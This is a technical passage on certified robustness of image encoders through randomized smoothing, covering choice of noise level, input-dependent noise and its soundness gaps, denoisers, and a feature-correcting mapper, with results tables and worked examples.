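Large pretrained encoders have usually had no noise training, and for them a higher σ may not even strengthen the guarantee. For attacks of norm at most b, Xia and colleagues prove a feature cosine bound of

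2Φ(Φ⁻¹(Ŝ) − b/σ) − 1,

provided that Φ⁻¹(Ŝ) exceeds b/σ. The bound follows from the same limit on Gaussian averages that gave the ceiling on Ŝ, and it holds for any fixed function of the noisy input that returns vectors of length one. It stays above 0.5 up to the radius

R = σ(Φ⁻¹(Ŝ) − 0.674),

where 0.674 is Φ⁻¹(0.75). They measured this radius for CLIP and two similar encoders, SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP, on 2,500 images from 50 ImageNet classes. The last two columns show the share of images whose bound exceeded 0.5 for attacks of norm 0.125 and 0.25.

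| Encoder, uncorrected | σ | Average radius | Norm 0.125 | Norm 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.25 | 0.118 | 41.0% | 0.1% |
| CLIP | 0.5 | 0.101 | 35.6% | 2.6% |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.25 | 0.130 | 59.2% | 2.0% |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.5 | 0.134 | 51.8% | 5.6% |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.25 | 0.068 | 16.2% | 0.0% |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.5 | 0.009 | 2.6% | 0.1% |

In the formula for R, σ multiplies a difference that depends on Ŝ. Noise lowers Ŝ and shrinks this difference, so doubling σ lengthens the radius only if the difference keeps more than half its size. Dividing the average radius by σ roughly estimates the difference. For SigLIP 2, it fell to just over half its size, from 0.52 to 0.27, and the radius barely changed. For CLIP, it fell from 0.47 to 0.20. For EVA-CLIP, it fell from 0.27 to 0.02, which corresponds to a drop in Ŝ from about 0.83 to 0.76, close to the 0.75 at which the radius is zero.

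Raising σ to 0.5 changed the distribution of guarantees in a way the averages don't show. Fewer images had a guarantee against attacks of norm 0.125, but more had one against attacks of norm 0.25. Images whose features withstood the noise gained from the higher σ, while others lost their guarantee completely.

Turning the formula round gives the score that a candidate σ would need:

Ŝ > Φ(0.674 + b/σ).

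For b = 0.25, the required score is 0.95 at σ = 0.25, 0.88 at σ = 0.5 and 0.82 at σ = 1. The average radii suggest that a typical CLIP image scored about 0.87 at σ = 0.25 and 0.81 at σ = 0.5, both below the requirement. For a classifier, Φ⁻¹((1 + γ)/2) replaces 0.674, where γ is the cosine threshold set by the classifier's margins. Tasks with narrow margins therefore need higher scores.

A σ that does badly in this test should still stay on the list if a correction is planned. All three encoders had larger average radii at σ = 0.5 than at 0.25 when used with the denoiser and smoothness mapper of Xia and colleagues.

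### Adversarial training did not bring tolerance of noise

FARE and TeCoA are encoders that already resist attacks, which makes them possible starting points for smoothing. The table lists their earlier classification results alongside those Xia and colleagues obtained on other tasks and with OpenFlamingo-9B, another language model that accepts images. Each cell gives base accuracy, then accuracy on images with Gaussian noise. The noise level was presumably σ = 0.25, which Xia and colleagues used for smoothing in the same experiments.

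| Model and task | Original encoder | FARE | TeCoA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, image classification | 92.4% → 80.4% | 93.4% → 72.8% | 88.2% → 59.2% |
| LLaVA, captions | 92% → 69% | 85% → 62% | 76% → 46% |
| LLaVA, questions about images | 54% → 44% | 49% → 38% | 38% → 32% |
| OpenFlamingo, captions | 81% → 55% | 75% → 47% | 65% → 30% |

The original encoder had the highest accuracy under noise in every row. The order was reversed when M-Attack was used against LLaVA's image classification, where accuracy was 8.2% with the original encoder, 55.4% with FARE and 67.4% with TeCoA. The cosine similarity between attacked and clean features followed the same order, at 0.427, 0.574 and 0.731. Resistance to attacks is therefore a poor guide to how an encoder will behave under smoothing, so developers have to measure its response to noise directly.

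The classification result is the most reliable of the four because it uses 500 images from ten classes, while the other tasks used only 100 each. The caption scores favour the original encoder, because a caption counted as correct if it resembled the unmodified model's caption for the clean image. Many of the questions can be answered from their text alone, which may explain why accuracy fell less on them. All four results are noisy accuracies, not smoothed ones.

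### Letting the noise level vary with the input

A single σ is a compromise between images. An image that is easy to classify could take more noise and gain a larger certified radius, while one near a decision boundary may need less noise to be classified correctly. In *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020) therefore chose a separate σ for each input. Their algorithm starts from the σ used in training, estimates the certified radius from noisy copies of the input, calculates how the radius would change with σ, and adjusts σ in small steps to increase the radius. It reduced σ from 0.5 to 0.368 for one image and raised it from 0.25 to 0.423 for another.

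For networks trained with Cohen and colleagues' method, adjusting the noise raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 49.0% to 53.6% on ImageNet and from 40.1% to 47.8% on CIFAR-10. Using the adjusted noise in training as well raised it to 58.4% and 50.4%. These comparisons use the best model for each radius and, for the new method, also the best number of adjustment steps, which may overstate its advantage somewhat.

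Smoothed accuracy improved little or not at all. Without the change in training, it rose from 66.6% to 67.8% on ImageNet and fell from 79.9% to 77.2% on CIFAR-10. The method is designed to enlarge the radius around whatever answer the starting σ gives, so in principle it cannot correct that answer.

If the system chooses σ separately for each input, the usual formula is not enough to justify the certified radii. The standard proof compares the clean and attacked images under the same noise distribution, but an attacker who changes the image can also change the σ that the system chooses.

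On images with many pixels, a tiny change in σ can invalidate the certificate. At 224 × 224 pixels and σ = 0.5, the noise has a typical length of 194, with a standard deviation of only 0.35. At σ = 0.49, the length is about 190. A base classifier could return "cat" for anything more than 192 away from a certain photograph and "dog" for anything closer. Nearly every noisy copy of the photograph would then be a "cat" at σ = 0.5, where the formula gives the largest radius that sampling allows, but a "dog" at σ = 0.49. If an invisible change to the photograph makes the system select 0.49, the answer flips well inside the supposedly certified region. Real networks are unlikely to behave like this, but the proof uses only the class probabilities, so it has to cover every classifier that fits them.

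*Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* turns this into a general limit. Suppose that the clean image uses σ₀, the attacked one uses a smaller σ₁, and each image has d values. A certificate based on the class probability p_A alone is impossible if

σ₁/σ₀ < √(1 − 2√(−ln(1 − p_A)/d)).

With p_A = 0.99, the ratio must be at least 0.995 for colour images of 256 × 256 pixels and 0.961 for CIFAR-10. These values are optimistic, because they account for the change in σ but not for the distance between the two images. *SmoothMix* (2021) independently concludes that σ must be almost constant within the region to be certified.

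Alfarra and colleagues recognised the gap and made the system store its earlier inputs, answers and certified regions. If a new input falls inside a stored region, the system returns the stored answer. It also trims any new region that overlaps one with a different answer. No such overlap occurred in their experiments, but this is weak evidence of safety because the certified radii reached only about 4, while unrelated ImageNet photographs are typically more than 100 apart.

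An attacker could get round the memory by submitting an altered photograph before the system has seen the original. If the system misclassified the altered photograph and the original later fell inside the stored region, the original would get the same wrong answer. *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2023) also objects that having to remember all earlier test inputs limits the method's practical relevance.

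Another remedy, from *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, needs no memory. It lets σ change only slowly with distance and accounts for the noise levels that nearby inputs could have. This eased some problems of constant noise on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, but *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) found no notable improvement in certified accuracy over a constant σ.

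*Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* combines several smoothed classifiers, each with its own fixed σ, and uses abstention to select which classifier's prediction to return. It reports much larger certified radii than the slowly varying design, and a better trade-off between radius and accuracy. The guarantee has to cover the abstentions as well as the final prediction, because an attacker could otherwise change which classifier is used.

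*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) proves that the ordinary certificate remains valid if the noise level σ is constant throughout the certified region, even if it differs elsewhere. A system can ensure this by smoothing the component that selects σ. If the selector's certified radius is 0.8 and the classifier's is 1.2 at the selected σ, the combined guarantee holds up to a radius of 0.8. The paper reports better results than earlier input-dependent methods at most radii, with a modest increase in computation. The method can also direct inputs to existing smoothed models that specialise in different noise levels.

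*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) raises the same concern about soundness and proposes a "certification-wise" choice of noise. The proof would hold if the noise were chosen for one clean image and kept the same for every altered version. But a deployed system may receive only the altered version and cannot know which noise was chosen for the original.

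This condition also applies to a smoothed encoder, because the feature cosine bound assumes the same σ for the clean and attacked images. Different tasks can safely use different noise levels as long as the image cannot influence the choice. For example, a service could use σ = 0.5 to recognise broad classes of objects and σ = 0.25 to match images with captions, where the margins are narrower.

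## Removing the noise before the encoder

A denoiser placed before the encoder is meant to turn each noisy copy back into an image like those the encoder was trained on. The system adds noise as before, denoises every copy, runs the unmodified encoder on the results and combines the outputs. The guarantee still applies because the denoiser counts as part of the base model.

The denoiser only has to remove Gaussian noise that the defender added. *Denoised Smoothing* describes this as turning adversarial defence into Gaussian denoising. The denoiser does not have to find the attacker's perturbation. Several earlier defences tried to do so, but stronger attacks later broke them.

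### Training a denoiser for a frozen classifier

The usual way to train a denoiser D is to minimise the pixel error, the average of ‖D(x + ε) − x‖² over training images and noise. *Denoised Smoothing* adds a stability loss, which measures whether the classifier gives the denoised image the same class as the clean one. If the classifier chooses class c for the clean image, the loss is

−log(probability that the classifier gives to c for the denoised image).

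The classifier stays fixed, and the error signal passes back through it to adjust the denoiser. Training the denoiser doesn't require labels, and using the true labels instead of the classifier's own predictions made little difference.

For ImageNet, the researchers trained a small convolutional denoiser on pixel error for about 9 hours on four GPUs, then fine-tuned it with the stability loss for another 36 to 42 hours. For cases where the defender cannot see inside the classifier, as with a commercial service, they computed the stability loss with a different classifier. The table shows their results for a ResNet-50. Each cell gives smoothed accuracy, then certified accuracy at the stated radius.

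| Radius | No denoiser | Denoiser tuned on another classifier | Denoiser tuned on the same classifier | Classifier trained on noise, no denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 49%, 32% | 69%, 48% | 67%, 50% | 70%, 62% |
| 0.5 | 12%, 4% | 56%, 31% | 60%, 33% | 70%, 52% |
| 1 | 0%, 0% | 34%, 12% | 38%, 14% | 62%, 39% |

Each cell uses the best noise level for its radius. For the classifier without noise training, these levels were apparently σ = 0.12, 0.25 and 0.5. A ResNet-50 has a base accuracy of about 76%, so smoothing at σ = 0.25 without a denoiser lowered accuracy by 64 points. The denoiser tuned on the same classifier recovered 48 of those points. At σ = 0.5, it recovered only half of the loss. The noise-trained classifier did better in every row, most clearly at the larger radii.

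The researchers also put their denoisers in front of four commercial image-recognition services, from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai. The denoisers raised certified accuracy on all four without having been trained on the services' models. The test used only 100 images, with 100 noisy copies of each.

### Why low pixel error can leave the features wrong

When noise hides a detail, a denoiser minimises expected squared pixel error by averaging all the images that could have produced the noisy one. Suppose a patch has fine black and white stripes, and the noise hides which stripes are black. Filling the patch with mid-grey gives a squared error of 0.25 per pixel. Drawing one of the two possible patterns at random gives an error of 0 half the time and 1 the other half, or 0.5 on average. The grey patch therefore has the lower expected error, but an encoder would recognise it as a plain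 surface, even though it would recognise either pattern as a striped one.

The size of the remaining error is a poor guide to its effect on the features, because pixel error weights all directions equally and the encoder is more sensitive to some than to others. A denoiser that is off by 0.05 per value on a 224 × 224 colour image leaves an error with an ℓ2 norm of about 19. Adversarial perturbations with a norm of 1 or less can change an ordinary classifier's answer, so a much larger error is harmless only if it avoids the directions to which the encoder is sensitive.

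A loss that includes the classifier can take these directions into account, but it sometimes makes the denoised image look worse. *Denoised Smoothing* shows an elephant at σ = 1 that has strange artefacts after the stability-tuned denoiser and looks better after the one trained on pixel error. The stability-tuned denoiser still gave higher certified accuracy on ImageNet, so a person choosing between denoisers by looking at their images could easily pick the wrong one.

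Certified accuracy can also rise while smoothed accuracy falls. On CIFAR-10, the best denoiser trained with the target classifier certified 41% of images at radius 0.5, compared with 20% for the best one trained with other classifiers. But the first denoiser's smoothed accuracy was lower, at 62% compared with 68%.

### Denoising with a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates images by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps. It learns to do this by training on images at every noise level, from almost clean to almost pure noise. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used a pretrained diffusion model as a denoiser, without further training it or the classifier.

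The model expects a noisy image in the form √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε, where ε is noise with standard deviation 1 and α falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the timestep t increases. Smoothing produces x plus noise of standard deviation σ, so the procedure has to convert one form into the other:

1. Convert σ to the model's pixel scale. Diffusion models usually take values from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, which doubles the noise level to s = 2σ.
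2. Find the timestep at which (1 − α)/α = s², or equivalently α = 1/(1 + s²).
3. Add the noise to the image and multiply the result by √α.
4. Run the diffusion model once at that timestep to estimate the clean image.
5. Classify the estimate, repeat with fresh noise and take a majority vote.

For σ = 0.5, s is 1 and α is 0.5, so the procedure multiplies the noisy image by 0.71. A smoothed encoder would average features in the last step instead of counting votes.

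On ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues combined a 552-million-parameter diffusion model with BEiT, a 305-million-parameter classifier with a base accuracy of 88.6%. The table shows certified accuracy by radius, with smoothed accuracy in the radius 0 column.

| σ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
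| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

Smoothing thus lowered accuracy by about 6, 12 and 29 points. In 2022, the 71.1% at radius 0.5 was 14 points above the best earlier result from any method. The advantage disappeared at large radii. At radius 3, the best earlier method certified 23.4%.

Some of the gain came from the classifier, which was far stronger than a ResNet-50 and had been trained on more data. A test on CIFAR-10 kept the diffusion model fixed and changed the classifier. At σ = 0.5, smoothing reduced accuracy from 95.2% to 65.8% for a network trained only on CIFAR-10, and from 97.9% to 77.0% for a vision transformer pretrained on a larger collection. The pretrained network evidently lost less accuracy on imperfectly denoised images.

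The range of noise in training also matters. Carlini and colleagues trained seven diffusion models on CIFAR-10 with different ranges and measured the transformer's accuracy on single denoised copies:

| Noise in the denoiser's training | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the level tested | 79.0% | 60.1% | 35.5% |
| Three levels: 0.25, 0.5 and 1 | 81.6% | 68.1% | 43.0% |
| All levels from 0 to 1 | 84.0% | 71.6% | 46.0% |
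| Full diffusion range | 85.5% | 72.3% | 44.8% |

A denoiser trained at one noise level failed at the others. The model trained at σ = 0.25 reached only 16.2% accuracy at σ = 0.5. More surprisingly, training on several levels improved accuracy at each one. Training on levels from σ = 0 to σ = 1 brought most of the benefit, so developers can probably get much of it by training a small denoiser instead of building a full diffusion model.

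### One step or many

Carlini and colleagues found that classifiers were more accurate on images denoised in one step rather than many, although generating an image from scratch works better with many steps. The noisy image already contains all the information the system has about the original. Each step of the standard procedure estimates the clean image, mixes that estimate with the current noisy image and adds fresh noise. The added noise can only destroy information, and the model then has to replace the lost information with plausible detail.

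At σ = 1, a single step produced blurry but mostly faithful images, while the full procedure produced sharp, realistic ones whose content had sometimes changed. By changing the content, the denoiser in effect determined part of the classification. One step also takes hundreds of times less computation, which matters because certification needs thousands of denoised copies per image.

However, the main problem seems to have been the fresh noise, not the number of steps. Carlini and colleagues tried a deterministic sampler, which adds no noise along the way, with 18 steps and 35 runs of the diffusion model per copy. It beat the single step on CIFAR-10 in every comparison. At σ = 1, accuracy on single denoised copies rose from 35.8% to 53.8% for the network trained only on CIFAR-10, but only from 50.8% to 54.0% for the transformer. Extra steps may therefore be worth the added computation when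 the noise is strong and the classifier handles blur poorly.

### What denoising does to the features of clean images

Classification accuracy can stay high even when features are damaged, because many distorted features are still classified correctly. In *Beyond Classification*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025) tested one-step diffusion denoising with DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder, on four tasks. In this part of the study, they added noise to clean images without attacking them, denoised the images and compared the resulting features with the originals.

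At the low noise setting, timestep 10, the cosine similarity was 0.99 and task performance hardly dropped. At the high setting, timestep 396, the similarity was between 0.50 and 0.61. With this diffusion model's usual noise schedule, these timesteps would correspond to σ of about 0.02 and 1. The good result therefore comes from a noise level more than ten times lower than the σ = 0.25 common in smoothing.

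| Task, smallest DINOv2 model | Clean images | After denoising at high noise |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 94.9% | 80.6% |
| Segmentation (overlap with the true regions) | 79.3% | 61.3% |
| Image retrieval (mean average precision) | 84.5% | 62.0% |
| Depth estimation (error, lower is better) | 0.55 | 0.79 |

Classification lost the smallest share of its performance, so a developer who tests only classification may underestimate the damage to an encoder used for several tasks. Larger models did not solve the problem. The largest DINOv2 was more accurate on clean images, but its depth error grew by 57% after denoising.

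Blur alone probably does not explain the loss. When Belousov and colleagues blurred the clean images with a filter 13 pixels wide, the features kept a cosine similarity of about 0.9 and classification accuracy was still 94.5%. Denoising at high noise levels also removed content. In one photograph, the main object, a boat, disappeared, and the segmentation map was empty.

### Training the classifier against misjudged noise

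The error in a denoised image follows directly from the error in the model's estimate of the noise. Let ε be the actual noise and ε̂ the estimate, both with a standard deviation of about 1. Subtracting the estimated noise from √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε and undoing the rescaling gives

x̂ = x + s(ε − ε̂), with s = √((1 − α)/α).

If the estimate is off by 0.1 per value, the pixel error is 0.05 at s = 0.5 and 0.2 at s = 2. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* argues that this error moves the images away from those the classifier trained on, a change known as covariate shift. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between clean and denoised versions grew steadily with σ, in ℓ2 norm and on a scale designed to match human perception.

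Retraining a large diffusion model to reduce the shift is expensive, so the paper trains the classifier to tolerate it. Carlini and colleagues had already fine-tuned classifiers on images denoised after random noise. The new method searches for noise that the denoiser handles badly. In symbols, it looks for classifier weights that minimise

the average over training images of max over ε of [−log(probability of the correct class for x̂(ε))].

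Finding the true maximum is impractical, so the algorithm draws random noise, denoises the image and computes the classifier's loss. It then changes every noise value by a small fixed amount in the direction that increases the loss, denoises again and trains the classifier on the result. The algorithm can adjust the noise several times before training or limit the total change, but most experiments used one adjustment and no limit.

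The table compares an unchanged classifier, fine-tuning with random noise and fine-tuning with the adversarial search. Each cell gives smoothed accuracy, then certified accuracy at the stated radius.

| Data, σ and radius | Unchanged | Random noise | Adversarial noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, σ = 0.5, radius 1.25 | 94.2%, 88.8% | 95.0%, 89.8% | 95.4%, 92.0% |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25, radius 0.5 | 78.4%, 45.2% | 79.0%, 57.0% | 76.4%, 59.8% |
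| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5, radius 1 | 62.0%, 23.0% | 72.8%, 42.8% | 75.2%, 46.6% |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 1, radius 1 | 38.6%, 15.6% | 61.6%, 37.6% | 60.0%, 42.2% |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.5, radius 1 | 73%, 54% | 76%, 59% | 79%, 64% |
| ImageNet, σ = 1, radius 2 | 59%, 30% | 67%, 39% | 68%, 40% |

The MNIST result used two search steps. More steps tended to help at large radii and hurt at small ones, besides lengthening the training.

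Fine-tuning with random noise produced most of the gain in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1, it raised smoothed accuracy by 23 points, and the adversarial search then lowered it by 1.6 points. The search mainly improved certified accuracy. The ImageNet results come from only 100 images, so the difference between 76% and 79% is three images. On MNIST, earlier methods without a denoiser remained better at small radii, and *SmoothMix* reached a smoothed accuracy of 98.8% at σ = 0.5.

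The gains may not come specifically from correcting misjudged noise. Changing the noise by Δ gives

√α · x + √(1 − α) · (ε + Δ) = √α · (x + sΔ) + √(1 − α) · ε,

which is exactly the input that would result from changing the image by sΔ and leaving the noise alone. The search is therefore also a form of adversarial training, which teaches a classifier to withstand altered images. This would explain why it helps most with certified accuracy. Either way, the method has to retrain the classifier, so it gives up the advantage of leaving a large shared model untouched.

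### The denoisers in Feature-Space Smoothing

Xia and colleagues keep the encoder frozen and train the denoiser to restore the encoder's features. The version they posted in January 2026 used a fine-tuned guided-diffusion model, from the same family as the ImageNet denoiser of Carlini and colleagues. The current version uses a U-Net with about 10 million parameters. A U-Net shrinks the image to capture its overall content, then enlarges it again, using shortcut connections to carry fine detail across.

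The U-Net's loss is

[1 − average cosine similarity between the denoised and clean features] + λ₁ · [pixel error],

with λ₁ = 0.25 in the experiments on language models. The first term equals 2(1 − Ŝ), where Ŝ is the Gaussian robustness score of the encoder with its denoiser. Reducing this term from 0.4 to 0.2, for instance, raises the score from 0.8 to 0.9. The denoiser thus trains directly on the quantity that determines the feature cosine bound. The pixel term keeps its output close to the original image.

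The cosine loss resembles the stability loss but needs no classes, so the same denoiser can serve captioning, retrieval and classification. It is also stricter, because it penalises every rotation of the feature equally, including those that would not affect any later task. The stability loss penalises only changes that alter the class.

The balance between the two terms depends on how the software computes the pixel error. The published formula uses the norm of the error, although its label suggests the mean squared error. For an error of 0.05 per value on a 224 × 224 image, the weighted pixel term would be 4.9 with the norm and 0.0006 with the mean square. The cosine term cannot exceed 2, so the pixel term would dominate with the norm and the cosine term would dominate with the mean square. Anyone reproducing the method would need to know which error the software uses before copying the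 weight.

During training, the system draws eight noisy copies of each image, denoises them and compares their features with those of the clean image. It trains the denoiser first, then the smoothness mapper. For the certification tests, Xia and colleagues trained both parts separately for each encoder, using only 5,000 images from 50 ImageNet classes. They tested on different images from the same classes, so the results show little about how the denoiser handles unfamiliar content. The COCO retrieval tests reused these parts, so some of the large drop in accuracy there may be due to scenes unlike the training images.

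### Choosing a denoiser and recognising its failures

For ordinary photographs, a pretrained diffusion model is the easiest denoiser to try because it needs no training, works at any σ and does not require access to the encoder's internals. Its main drawback is its size. The ImageNet model of Carlini and colleagues has about 55 times as many parameters as the U-Net, and they report 1.5 seconds per image for the diffusion model and classifier together. If that figure applies to each noisy copy, a smoothed encoder with eight copies would take 12 seconds per image.

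A small denoiser makes more sense for a service that handles many images or has unusual ones. The developer can train it on the service's own images and through its encoder. Published ImageNet results do not show which type of denoiser preserves accuracy better, because *Denoised Smoothing* and Carlini and colleagues used different classifiers. It is sensible to test both types in front of the same encoder at the planned σ, and to keep the small one if its smoothed accuracy is close enough.

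Blurred and invented detail affect the features differently. Blur tends to affect all noisy copies of an image in the same way, so their features agree with one another but not with the clean feature. Their average then has a length close to one but low clean fidelity, and adding more noisy copies cannot correct this. Accuracy is likely to fall first on text, small objects and closely related species.

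Invented detail often varies from copy to copy. An animal may have sharp spots in one denoised image and sharp stripes in another. The features then differ, which shortens their average, but the clean fidelity may stay high because the differences partly cancel. A denoiser that invents the same detail every time is more dangerous. For example, one trained mostly on dogs could turn every indistinct animal into a dog. The copies would then lead to the same wrong answer, which the system may even certify.

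Unfamiliar kinds of image, such as medical scans or pages of text, make both failures more likely because the denoiser was trained on other material. A test with very little noise can reveal some of these problems early. In experiments by Belousov and colleagues, the features of photographs kept a cosine similarity of 0.99 at the low noise setting. A much lower value at similar noise suggests that the denoiser does not suit the images, or that the software uses the wrong timestep or pixel scale.

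## Correcting the features after the encoder

Even a good denoiser leaves errors in the image, and the encoder turns them into errors in the feature. A second network placed after the encoder can correct some of these. Xia and colleagues call theirs the residual smoothness mapper. "Residual" means that the network computes a change to the feature instead of a completely new one:

corrected feature = z̃ + M(z̃, σ),

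where z̃ is the encoder's feature of one denoised noisy copy and M is the mapper. The system corrects every noisy copy in this way, rescales each result to length one, because the proof of the feature cosine bound assumes that length, and then takes the average.

The mapper receives only the feature, so it cannot restore anything the encoder has lost. If noisy photographs of a wolf and a husky produce the same feature, the mapper makes the same correction to both. It can still correct errors that follow a pattern. For example, if noise shifts the features of most images towards "grainy", removing that shift helps all of them. In an early ablation, the mapper alone increased CLIP's average certified radius from 0.41 to 0.51, compared with 0.46 for the denoiser alone.

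When a noisy feature could have come from several clean ones, a compromise between them minimises the expected loss based on cosine similarity. Suppose a noisy feature comes from a wolf in 70% of cases and a husky in 30%, and the two clean features are at right angles. Always returning the wolf's feature gives an average cosine similarity of 0.70. The highest possible average is 0.76, from a vector 23° away from the wolf's feature, towards the husky's. A denoiser trained on pixel error makes a similar compromise when it replaces uncertain stripes with grey. But the compromise between features is less harmful to a classifier because it is still closer to the feature of the more likely animal.

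### Inside the mapper

The mapper consists of three blocks, each of which adds a small change to the feature. In LLaVA, the encoder's output is a sequence of several hundred vectors, called tokens, which correspond to patches of the image. Each position within these vectors is a channel. A block works as follows:

1. Normalise each token so that its values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
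2. Compute a scale g and a shift b for every channel from the noise level, using a small network: (g, b) = W₂ · GELU(W₁σ). W₁ and W₂ are learned weights, and GELU is a smooth function that suppresses most negative values.
3. Pass the normalised tokens through parallel branches. An MLP, here a network of two layers, processes each token separately. A depthwise convolution combines neighbouring tokens within each channel. The first block also has an attention layer, which can combine information from distant parts of the image.
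4. Add the outputs of the branches, giving the convolution half weight: h = h_attention + h_MLP + 0.5 · h_convolution.
5. Divide h by its length to obtain a unit direction v.
6. Compute a step size a · σᵏ, where a = softplus(MLP(σ, log σ)) and k = softplus(MLP(σ)). These MLPs are small and separate from the one in step 3. The function softplus(t) = ln(1 + eᵗ) keeps a and k positive.
7. Calculate the residual and add it to the feature that entered the block:

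Δz = c ⊙ [(1 + g) ⊙ (a · σᵏ · v) + b].

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication channel by channel, and c is a learned damping factor for each channel, with an initial value of 0.0005.

The shift b depends only on σ, so it moves every image's feature by the same amount and can correct a shift that all images share. A much simpler mapper would make only this correction, by adding the average difference between clean and noisy features over the training images to each noisy feature. If the full mapper doesn't beat this simple version on new images, its other parts are probably not worth including.

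Because step 5 divides the correction by its length, the branches determine its direction and σ determines its size, apart from the channel scaling. Every noisy copy therefore moves by roughly the same distance, even if its feature was already correct. The mapper can still avoid spoiling such a feature by changing only its length, which rescaling then undoes. A later block can also reverse an earlier block's step.

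The small damping factor makes the mapper almost inactive at the start of training. If the undamped step has length 1, the first residual has length 0.0005 and rotates a unit-length feature by at most 0.03°. Training therefore starts from the encoder's own features rather than random distortions of them. Starting the damping factor at exactly zero would be less practical because it multiplies everything else in the block, so the branches would receive no training signal until it changed.

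The published equations leave a few details to the implementer. The logarithm of σ is undefined at σ = 0, where one of the losses evaluates the mapper, so the code needs a small minimum value, such as 0.001, inside the logarithm. Step 5 also needs a small constant in the denominator in case h is zero. The equations use the same symbol for a feature before and after normalisation, but the block should add its residual to the unnormalised feature. Otherwise it would change the feature even when the residual was zero.

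Some encoders return a single vector per image instead of a sequence of tokens. Attention over one token is a linear map, and the convolution has no neighbours to combine, so it only rescales each channel. The MLP then provides most of the correction, and a developer could leave out the other two branches. Even with many tokens, the convolution captures only part of the image's geometry, because it runs along the sequence, where horizontally adjacent patches are usually next to each other but vertically adjacent ones are a whole row apart.

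### A correction in two dimensions

In an invented two-dimensional example, the clean feature is (1, 0), at an angle of 0°. At σ = 0.25, three noisy copies have features at 50°, 30° and −20°. The mapper corrects each feature once, moving it a distance of 0.4 in a direction it has learned for features in that region.

| Feature of the noisy copy | Residual | Sum | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
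| (0.64, 0.77), at 50° | (0.24, −0.32) | (0.88, 0.45) | (0.89, 0.45), at 27° |
| (0.87, 0.50), at 30° | (0.24, −0.32) | (1.11, 0.18) | (0.99, 0.16), at 9° |
| (0.94, −0.34), at −20° | (0.32, 0.24) | (1.26, −0.10) | (1.00, −0.08), at −5° |

Before correction, the three features average (0.82, 0.31), which has length 0.87 and cosine similarity 0.94 with the clean feature. After correction, they average (0.96, 0.18), with length 0.97 and cosine similarity 0.98. The error in direction falls from 21° to 10°.

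The mean cosine similarity of the individual copies rises from 0.82 to 0.96, which raises the Gaussian robustness score Ŝ from 0.91 to 0.98. If these three copies represented the noise exactly, the feature cosine bound for an attack of norm 0.125 would rise from 0.59 to 0.88.

The sums in the third column need rescaling because their average inner product with the clean feature is 1.08. The formula for the score would then give 1.04, but Φ⁻¹ is defined only between 0 and 1. Without rescaling, copies with longer features would also count for more in the average. A language model may need features of a different length, but the system can multiply the final average by a fixed constant without changing its cosine similarities.

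The example also shows the disadvantage of a fixed step size. If a fourth copy had a feature at 5° and received the same residual as the first, it would end up at −11°, further from the clean feature than before. The mapper has to learn a different direction for such features.

### What each loss prevents

Xia and colleagues train the mapper without labels. The loss compares features of noisy copies with the feature of the same image without noise, and has three terms:

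[1 − average cosine similarity between the corrected and clean features] + λ₂ · [difference in channel statistics] + λ₃ · [size of the residual at σ = 0].

The first term directly raises the score Ŝ and is the only part of the loss that makes the corrected feature point in the right direction. The first version of the paper prints this term with a plus sign before the cosine similarity. Minimising that formula would turn the corrected features away from the clean ones, so an implementation needs the minus sign.

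Cosine similarity ignores length, so the first term cannot keep features at a length suited to a language model. A mapper trained on this term alone could also make some channels too large while keeping the direction mostly right. When several clean features are possible, its output falls between them, which tends to make tokens more alike than they should be.

The second term discourages such changes by comparing each channel's mean and standard deviation across the corrected tokens with those across the clean tokens. It cannot replace the cosine term, because the two statistics do not depend on the order of the tokens. If one channel has the values 0.2 and 0.8 in two clean tokens, a mapper could swap them and still match the mean of 0.5 and the standard deviation of 0.3. The features of a boat and the water beside it might then be swapped.

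In the experiments on language models, λ₂ was 100, but the influence of the statistics term also depends on whether the software averages or sums the squared differences over channels. A single feature of length one with 768 channels has no spread across tokens, so the statistics term compares each value with its clean counterpart. The weighted term is then about 0.26 times the cosine term if the software averages, and 200 times if it sums. As with the denoiser's pixel error, copying the weight without knowing this detail could produce a very different mapper.

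The third term, an identity loss with weight λ₃ = 0.25, penalises any change the mapper makes to a clean feature when σ = 0. Without it, the mapper could alter features even when there was no noise to correct.

### A perfectly stable and useless feature

A mapper can become extremely stable by discarding what distinguishes one image from another. Suppose a developer scores the corrected encoder by comparing its noisy features with its own clean features, and trains the mapper to raise that score. The mapper could then return the same vector for every image. Noisy and clean features would match, so the score would be 1 and the formula would give a feature cosine bound of 1 for attacks of any size.

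A classifier using this vector would choose the same class every time. With 50 equally common classes, its smoothed accuracy and its certified accuracy at every radius would both be 2%. The model would be useless, even though its certificate would be correct because no attack could change the answer.

A milder form of collapse is harder to notice. Let m be a unit vector at right angles to all the features, and suppose that the mapper adds 3m to every feature before rescaling. Two images whose features were at right angles now have a cosine similarity of

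(0 + 9)/(1 + 9) = 0.9.

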